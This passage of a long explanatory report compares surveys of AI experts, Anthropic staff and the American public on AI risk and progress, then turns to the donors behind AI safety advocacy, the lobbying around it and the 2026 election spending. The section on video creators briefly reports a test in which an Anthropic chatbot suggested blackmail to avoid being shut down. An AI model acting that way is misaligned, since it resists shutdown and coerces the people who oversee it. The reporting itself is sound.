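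Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or roughly 125 people. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. But the ranking depends a good deal on how they divided the categories. Adding "alignment and control", "advanced AI", unspecified "safety" fears and "disempowerment" to existential risk would raise its share to up to 12%, more than malicious use, although some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Splitting or merging other categories would also change the ranking, but not the finding that no single worry dominated.

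The London team criticises surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction, especially one that AI Impacts ran in 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They recruited 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues and gave each participant one of three similar questions about extinction. For the most general question, 1,321 people estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

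O'Donovan and colleagues object that such a question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty behind a number and doesn't let them describe risk in another way. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. They are right that the numbers are fragile. When the question asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general. The narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

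The complaint that probabilities hide disagreement is less convincing, because the figures show a deeply divided field. Half the answers to the general question were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% to produce a mean of 16.2%.

The London team's 3% is a share of respondents, while the AI Impacts 5% is the median probability that respondents gave. A researcher could think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity, be certain that it already spreads misinformation, and name misinformation as her greatest worry. If every researcher answered this way, the AI Impacts median would be 5% and nobody in the London team's survey would mention extinction.

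A 5% chance of losing everybody is an enormous danger, so researchers who give that figure but worry more about other harms may not take it very seriously. The doubling of the median suggests that many of the numbers were rough guesses. Another possible explanation is that people don't worry in proportion to the danger. They often worry more about a mortgage payment than about nuclear war, and they may give most thought to harms that are close or that they can do something about. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although many had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety research. Widespread but shallow concern would fit both the London figure and the AI Impacts one.

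O'Donovan and colleagues also overinterpret their 3% figure when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed.

Low response rates could bias the results in either direction. In an extreme case of self-selection, attendees at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied gave a median answer of around 50% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the talk began. The AI Impacts and London surveys invited researchers from across the field, so neither is likely to be distorted that badly.

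### What the dates mean now

The AI Impacts respondents and the British public answered in 2023, and the experts in the Pew and London surveys answered in 2024. AI has since advanced faster than many specialists expected. The surveys are still useful for comparing experts with laypeople, because the differences depend partly on training and outlook, but the 3% and 5% figures come from experts who had not yet seen the systems of 2026.

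Pew's 2026 polls covered only the public, so the closest thing to a repeat of its comparison with experts comes from a monthly panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's 56%. The public's is 25 points higher than in Pew's survey, but this is not good evidence that Americans had warmed to AI, because the institute says its public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, reweighted to match the population. Weighting can correct for their ages and incomes but not for their unusual interest in such questions. The experts are also a chosen panel, made up of computer scientists, economists, industry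 staff and policy specialists. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

A few weeks later, results from the same panel showed that experts thought an AI disaster more likely than the public did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. In Pew's 2024 survey, by contrast, 35% of the public and 20% of experts had thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause "major harm to humans" within 20 years. The questions are not equivalent, because a disaster that killed 50 people would meet the panel's definition, but many experts might not call it major harm to humans in general. The panel's members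 of the public also usually expected AI to advance more slowly than the experts did, which would give it less opportunity to cause disasters. Experts who expect both more accidents and a better country resemble the ambivalent scientists in Bao's survey.

The panel's experts also estimated the probability that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will progress.

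The experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies did. In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by then. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that overall unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The panel's industry staff did not forecast systematically faster progress than its economists or academics, although Anthropic staff, who answered a separate survey in 2026, had higher expectations than the American public. The independent experts may have been too cautious, so the gap between their forecasts and the executives' is not necessarily a measure of salesmanship. The panel's median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the hardest in mathematics,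 by 2040. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one in 88 hours.

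## What Anthropic's staff and other Americans expect of AI

The expert surveys of 2024 mostly reached academics, so they are a poor guide to what people inside a leading AI company expect. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, polled its own staff and had a polling company ask American adults mostly the same questions. It published the results on 16 October as *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Few of these employees belong to the technology elite, but their pay depends on one of that elite's companies.

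The staff poll ran from 9 to 12 August and drew 1,334 answers from all departments, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report. The researchers did not weight the answers, so departments with more replies count for more. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults between 11 and 23 August.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), calls its sample of the public representative, but the sample comes from an opt-in panel, so the usual doubts about such panels apply. Morning Consult screened responses for speed and attention, but some odd answers remained. Among those with an opinion, 12% thought AI could already make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and 19% thought it would never write routine business emails as well as a skilled professional.

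### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. They parted over the next few years.

| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of own working hours AI could handle by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' hours |
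| A suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Median economic growth in 2030, worked out from the answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The public could answer "not sure", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out of the percentages. Counting them would have lowered the 39% figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff could not choose "not sure", but they could skip a question.

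Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do more of their own work than other Americans expected of theirs. Differences in occupation explain surprisingly little of this, even though Anthropic employs many programmers and no bus drivers. Among Americans in management, professional, sales and office jobs, the median answer was that AI would be able to handle 27% of their own hours. Yet the same people's answers about eight tasks, from emails to Nobel-level science, implied that it would be able to handle 71% of such work. They expected AI to be able to do much more of office work in general than of their own, and this gap was much smaller among Anthropic's staff.

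### Whether the groups disagree about economics

An Anthropic employee and an Ohio bookkeeper might both expect AI to be able to do 60% of their own work by 2030 but disagree about how that would affect unemployment. The employee might think that people who lose their jobs will soon find better ones, while the bookkeeper expects high unemployment. If Anthropic's staff were generally more optimistic in this way, expecting AI to do more of their own work would raise their unemployment forecasts less than it would raise other Americans'.

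Sacher and colleagues found no such difference. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link between the two answers was very similar. The researchers conclude that staff and the public have had different experiences of what AI can do, but do not seem to have different theories of the labour market.

This is a reasonable reading of one link, but it doesn't cover all of economics. Only 5% of American workers expected AI to do at least 80% of their work, so the comparison has the least data at the level most of Anthropic's staff expect. Respondents could also have given higher answers to both questions because they had a general sense that AI will change everything, without reasoning from one answer to the other.

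### How answers became growth forecasts

The researchers calculated the growth figures in the table by putting each person's answers into an economic model, so the figures are not respondents' own growth forecasts. The calculations used answers from 3,259 adults and 1,093 staff who had completed the necessary questions.

The model treats the economy as a great many tasks. It takes five things from each respondent: how many of the eight tasks AI will be able to do, how often people will use it for them, how much time it saves, how often it works alone, and how long someone who loses a job to AI will need to find another occupation. For small changes, the gain in the economy's efficiency is roughly

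labour's share of income × share of work AI can do × share of that work people use it for × gain per task

The median American expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks. In the model, this amounts to 71% of knowledge work, or 44% of all work. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of what it could do and to save a third of the time, a gain of 0.44 on the model's logarithmic scale. Labour earns 60% of income, so the initial gain is 0.60 × 0.44 × 0.40 × 0.44, or a little under 5%. In the model, higher returns then attract investment in computers and other capital, which adds to output. The median result across respondents was an economy 8.6% larger in 2030 than without AI.

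Time savings have a large effect in this calculation. If a person says that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time, the gain is 1.39, about three times the public's median. Raising the number of tasks from six to all eight increases the result by only a third. This fits Park's account of the report's appendix, in which beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap in growth.

Respondents, however, answered the question about time savings from their own experience with today's AI at work, or that of a worker they had heard of. The model uses their answers as the savings in 2030. Much of the gap between 17.1% and 5.4% therefore comes from differences in the present-day savings the two groups reported, even though they largely agreed on what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff may have better tools or more practice with them, or they may overestimate the time they save. In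 a review of evidence on AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, Lobentanzer (2026) found systematic differences between expected and actual productivity gains.

Korinek and colleagues also assume that AI affects only knowledge work, with no rapid advance in robots, and that one new task appears for people for every four that AI automates. The model omits catastrophes, financial crises and the possibility that laid-off workers stop spending, any of which could lower growth. It also omits some of the ways AI could speed up AI research, which could raise growth.

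Even the public's 5.4% would exceed the American economy's 4.7% growth in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The staff's 17.1% is higher than the 15.4% in the scenario the company's economists call "extreme". According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the outside economists who read a draft thought this scenario was better treated as a thought experiment, while more than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) mentions an essay co-written by the economist Ben Moll, who also read the draft, as an example of doubt about the dramatic growth in some of the scenarios.

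### What the public feared and whom it trusted

For the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them and rated how worried they were. The most common worry was job loss (64%), followed by cognitive dependency (56%), meaning that people come to rely on AI until they can't think for themselves, and misinformation (52%). Respondents worried more about criminals, terrorists and governments misusing AI than about AI "going rogue".

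The question was prompted, but respondents did not simply tick everything. For 17 of the 20 harms, a majority said they were not worried.

Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. Using AI might reassure people, or people who worry less might be quicker to try it. But Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of Claude users, found that those whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. That fits the link between automation and unemployment in the expectations survey better than the idea that using AI reassures people.

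Only 15% of Americans in the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. For comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. These figures suggest that a forecast from Anthropic's staff will not persuade many Americans merely because insiders made it, though a person can distrust a company's decisions and still believe its forecasts.

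### Knowledge, selection or interest

Anthropic's staff may expect more of AI because they have seen more of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company published on the same day as the expectations survey, reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was also producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, which is better evidence of the tools' effect than comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. More code does not necessarily mean better software, and somebody has to check it. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

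MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that, across 68 forecasts, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted much faster progress than the public did. The panel's academics and policy specialists have little to gain from Anthropic's success, so company pay is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the panel's experts were more cautious than the heads of AI companies, so their forecasts support the staff's view that progress will be faster than the public expects, but not the staff's view of how much faster.

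AI news may have changed the public's views. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults from 17 to 24 September, after OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize Problem on 8 September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the biggest change on any item. The survey doesn't show whether respondents had heard of OpenAI's result, but if one result in the news could shift views this much, working with the most advanced systems every day could plausibly shift them more.

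Anthropic may also attract people who already expected a great deal of AI. People who think AI will transform the world by 2030 have more reason to apply for a job there than people who think it is a fad. Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the survey, had been writing about very rapid growth from human-level AI since at least 2023. He now heads Anthropic's studies of the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). One career proves nothing about 1,334 employees, but Anthropic suspected a similar effect in the Public Record, where it attributed the heaviest AI users' lower level of worry partly to the outlook of early adopters. People who joined because they expected a great deal may have judged the technology correctly, but this selection makes 91% agreement among staff much weaker evidence than it would be if they had arrived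 with ordinary views and changed their minds.

Critics will most naturally suspect that insiders gain if people believe the forecast. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) argues that bold claims from Silicon Valley provided the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Software that can soon do most of an office worker's job is worth far more than software that tidies up emails, and Anthropic had investors to convince. It published the survey on 16 October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted on 27 October that the company had filed its prospectus with the American securities regulator, and Anthropic's *Announcements* says its investor roadshow began on 10 November. By the end of that month it was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

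The timing is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. One employee's answer in an internal poll could hardly affect the share price. Still, people may sincerely believe what is in their interest to believe, and the company chose to publish the averages. Readers can't know whether it would have released a survey in which its staff expected little of AI.

The forecast's content also makes it an awkward sales pitch. Employees who expected AI to do most of their work tended to expect higher unemployment, which invites regulation, and more than 1,100 people at AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking for help to pace AI development. Still, employers can take a warning that AI will replace office workers as a reason to buy AI products.

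Better data could separate these explanations. Anthropic could ask job applicants the same questions before deciding whom to hire, then ask the recruits again a year later. Their expectations would be high from the start if believers select themselves, and would rise after they joined if access to the systems persuades people. Researchers could rule out the influence of colleagues by lending the same tools to randomly chosen outsiders for several months. They could test for self-interest by comparing employees who do similar work but own very different amounts of stock, or by paying respondents for accurate forecasts, which should lower the answers of anyone who was exaggerating. Anthropic could begin by publishing its existing results by department and length of service.

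Researchers can also compare predictions with what later happens. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, does this for businesses' predictions of their own AI use. Adoption was slower than the firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their expectations. The question about the eight tasks covered 2027 as well as 2030, so researchers will be able to check part of the disagreement between Anthropic's staff and the public fairly soon.

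The Nobel question is a poor test because prize committees often wait many years and people can argue about what counts as "Nobel-level". It is much easier to check whether AI can run a small online business at a profit with no human employees, which 52% of the public expected by 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a bolder prediction in May 2026. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* reports that he expected companies run solely by AI to be earning millions of dollars within 18 months, or by about November 2027. The case for trusting the staff's forecasts over the public's will be stronger if such companies appear and weaker if they don't, whether the staff formed those forecasts at Anthropic or before they applied.

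## The donors who paid for AI safety advocacy

Critics who suspect AI companies of profiting from talk of powerful AI also ask who funds the non-profits that warn about it. Since 2015, much of the money has come from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna; Jaan Tallinn, an early member of Skype; and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

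### Where the money came from

Moskovitz and Tuna give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Their adviser, Open Philanthropy, began making grants for AI safety in 2015 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give more than $4 billion across all causes. Coacci (2025) reports in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that their largest grants include at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium and $200 million to Evidence Action, both of which work on public health.

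Only a rough total is available for all donors' spending on AI alone. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of this funding. It was appealing for more donors, so it had a reason to make the field look small.

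Open Philanthropy thought the stakes justified funding AI safety early, even if the odds were not high. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that nobody knew which policies would help, so the organisation paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists.

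Tallinn tied his giving to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under a five-year pledge from 2020, his commitment for 2024 was 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year, or $42 million. He gave $51 million in grants, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, and promised at least $10 million more for a 2025 grant round. One reader of the overview thanked him for helping to launch *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

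Buterin's gift was larger and partly accidental. During a craze for joke cryptocurrencies in 2021, he received a large number of unsolicited Shiba Inu tokens and gave many of them to the Future of Life Institute. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million. The institute converted the tokens into roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026). BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that Buterin had expected the tokens to raise no more than $10–25 million.

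In March 2026 Buterin said he was no longer closely aligned with the Future of Life Institute, which in his view had moved from a broad programme on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. But his gift had no conditions, and the institute had put part of it into an endowment, so it depended less on his approval than most advocacy groups do on their main donor's. The institute's *Finances* page calls him its "largest donor by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, by contrast, sits on its five-member board. The institute did little fundraising in 2025 and still spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other organisations and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

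### The Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds for policy work. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists some of the offices. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's work on AI regulation, and each of his three chief allies on the subject had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

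In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, explained how the fellowship worked. Fellows took about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington operates. They and the host offices then interviewed each other, and if both sides agreed, Horizon paid the fellow to work there full time for a year or two. Most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for government staff in this way, so a senator could get an AI specialist without paying the salary.

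Politico's sources alleged a conflict of interest. They also feared that a network focused on long-term dangers would divert Congress from rules against present harms, rules that would restrict technology firms sooner. This second concern is the distraction hypothesis applied to lawmakers' time, in a case where the donor and the offices are named.

Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". The funder had housed the programme at first because he had no non-profit of his own, and it gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. He said Horizon took no positions on policy, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on subjects far removed from extinction risk, such as checking AI tools for unfairness or running a federal scheme for free Covid tests. He also said that former employees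 of AI companies were sometimes the companies' sharpest critics.

These answers deal with instructions from donors, but a donor can influence an office without giving any. People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe are probably more likely to hear of such a fellowship and apply, and a busy senator may rely heavily on the one person in the office who understands the subject. The fellows' influence can also outlast the grant. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

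Zwetsloot said he wanted a wide range of donors, and Horizon had others, but it still depended heavily on one couple. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

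Open Philanthropy's published views support part of the critics' case. Berger and Oehlsen, who run it, write that they often find regulation of smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive" and are usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. Someone who wants Congress to deal first with biased hiring software has reason to object to a funder with these views paying for congressional staff. But Berger and Oehlsen also favour requiring large AI developers to adopt safety practices, which companies are unlikely to welcome as a diversion. They say they deliberately support people who disagree with them, and cite two papers by groups they had funded. One suggested that AI could help novices to develop new pathogens, and the other found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack.

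Tim Stretton, of the Project on Government Oversight, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". His claim fits poorly with the fellows' known work, since two of those the Examiner describes worked on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and cost American chipmakers business. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones.

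### Journalists and video creators

Berger and Oehlsen also say they value public awareness of AI and good journalism about it. Transformer, a news outlet on AI policy, discloses in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The same article includes an accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests, so the funding does not prevent all criticism, but it could still affect which subjects reporters cover.

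For about ten years, the donors mostly tried to persuade elite institutions rather than the public, though they did pay for some popular material. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* page, a machine-compiled record of grants, lists $3 million from Open Philanthropy in March 2022 for short videos by Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel that covers far more than AI.

In 2026 safety groups appealed to the public much more directly by recruiting people who already had audiences online. The Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for about a dozen video creators, including former climate campaigners and a woman who had made videos about books. They had to devote 60% of their output during the fellowship to AI's effects on society, and could cover jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000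 a month on such work.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid other people because their videos reached far more viewers than its own. The videos on its YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. SciShow's host, Hank Green, accepted the sponsorship but told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the other views seriously.

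The wording of a video's title can matter as much as its funding. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. It attracted little interest until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the new title alone would have given viewers little idea that the event was a test.

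### Stakes in the companies

The donors helped build the industry they warned about. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, later joined the company (Fortune, 2025). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes making the same move after leading the grantmaker's team for testing its own beliefs about AI. Tallinn has also paid into an AI safety research fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

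Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle that reinvests the returns. This weakens the charge that they warn about AI to make themselves richer, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. If the returns pay for grants, a higher share price means more money for the causes they care about, and the people who choose the grants may hesitate to support campaigns that would shut Anthropic down.

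Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has complained that funders avoided public campaigns for a pause because these could reduce their influence with AI companies. A reader's comment under *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited this complaint in 2023. By March 2026 she was accusing Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refused grant is weak evidence of motive, since a funder may simply think a pause is a bad idea. Coefficient has long favoured technological progress in general, and it complains in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that people wrongly think it opposes AI.

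Money from Anthropic could soon far exceed anything these donors have given. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and Transformer cited an estimate that each held about 1.8% of the company. If those stakes have not shrunk, the pledges would come to about a tenth of Anthropic, or some $100 billion at its value in late November 2026. Some likely recipients check the safety of Anthropic's models. One of them, the evaluation group METR, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts it from large laboratories.

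Relations between Anthropic and the wider movement had become hostile by then. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco offices demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was trying to show that a business could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that rivals would have to compete on safety. The protest shows that the movement did not exist to promote Anthropic. But the protesters and the big donors are different people, so it doesn't show that the donors' investments had no influence on their grants.

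### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, and the philosopher Émile Torres think the donors' beliefs explain their giving better than their investments do. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in *First Monday* in 2024, takes its name from the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope, in different ways, that technology will transform human beings or spread intelligence through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

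Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that those ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. In their account, people who expect AI to bring utopia and people who fear it will bring extinction both believe in a machine of almost unlimited power, and so feel entitled to steer its development. They argue that the systems these people build meanwhile harm marginalised people and concentrate power. This would explain why donors who feared AI gave money to OpenAI and Anthropic.

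Some of the history is accurate. Nick Bostrom, whose book alarmed Musk, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But using this history to discredit current warnings about AI is guilt by association. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and researchers still use their methods, including the p-value.

The label also groups together people who want opposite things. Ozy Brennan made this objection in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle", an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, and the donors illustrate it. Moskovitz and Tuna's largest grants went to global health, which has little to do with settling space. Buterin fell out with the institute he had made rich. Coefficient Giving calls itself strongly in favour of technology, while the institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence. A theory that fits both the people racing to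 build AI and the people trying to stop them can't predict what a donor will pay for, though Gebru and Torres could answer that people with related ideologies often disagree.

Gebru and Torres make a better argument in their paper when they urge researchers not to build a machine that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as reading X-rays, because they know what it should do, but they cannot test an all-purpose machine in the same way. This argument does not depend on anybody's ancestry or friends, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it.

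### Whether the money created the fear

The timing of the donations does not fit well with Sacks's implied claim that Americans would think better of AI if rich donors had not paid people to frighten them. In Monmouth University's poll of spring 2015, 44% of Americans were already worried about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The Future of Life Institute had not yet distributed Musk's donation at that point. Open Philanthropy's grant to the institute came that August, and Buterin's gift came six years later. Worry had risen by January 2023, before the pause letter and the extinction statement, but the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good had hardly changed.

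The paid videos came later still. By August 2024, before the Future of Life Institute started its media programme, only 17% of Americans in Pew's survey expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. The videos also reached only a small share of Americans. ControlAI's two sponsored videos had 3.4 million views in total. Even if every view had come from a different American adult, they would have reached little more than 1% of adults, and many viewers must have lived elsewhere or watched both.

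People's main fears also differ from the ones the donors paid to spread. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among the AI concerns it asked about, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The foundation would presumably have preferred the opposite. Some of the funded creators talk about jobs, but people had plenty of other reasons to worry about work, including predictions from the heads of AI companies.

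The money more plausibly affected what specialists, journalists and lawmakers discussed. It paid for researchers years before ChatGPT, for staff in Congress, and for the institute that organised the pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. News of those campaigns reached far more people than ControlAI's channel did, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that reading about extinction can shift opinion slightly. The donors' effect is hard to separate from that of improvements in AI, which also gave people more to worry about.

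### The companies' lobbying

Safety advocates often describe themselves as outspent by the industry. Whether they are depends on which sums one compares.

| Who spent the money | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2022 | Nearly $69 million | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
| Good Ventures | 2023 | $11.8 million | Grants to Horizon |
| Tallinn | 2024 | $51 million | All his grants |
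| All AI safety donors | 2024 | Roughly $450–750 million | Research, training, policy and publicity |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $46.2 million | All its activities |

The five companies' figure comes from Lazzaro and is older than the others. The donors' combined total was several times larger, so it is hard to present AI safety as a movement of poorly funded outsiders. But much of that money paid for laboratory research and scholarships, which do not directly persuade senators. The institute's $5.8 million for media and outreach is closer to lobbying, and it is about a twelfth of what the five companies spent.

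The companies' figure has the opposite fault of leaving out most of their means of persuasion, including advertising, gifts to think tanks, fellowships and the campaign money that both sides later spent on elections. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association.

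## Technology money in the American elections of 2026

In the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, rich people from the technology industry funded campaigns on both sides of the argument over AI regulation, mostly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, for example on television advertisements attacking a candidate, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns.

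Super PACs have to report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. But if a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the public learns the non-profit's name and usually not who funded it. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

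### The donors and their aims

The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). The network favors light regulation of AI and a single national standard that would override state laws. It supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

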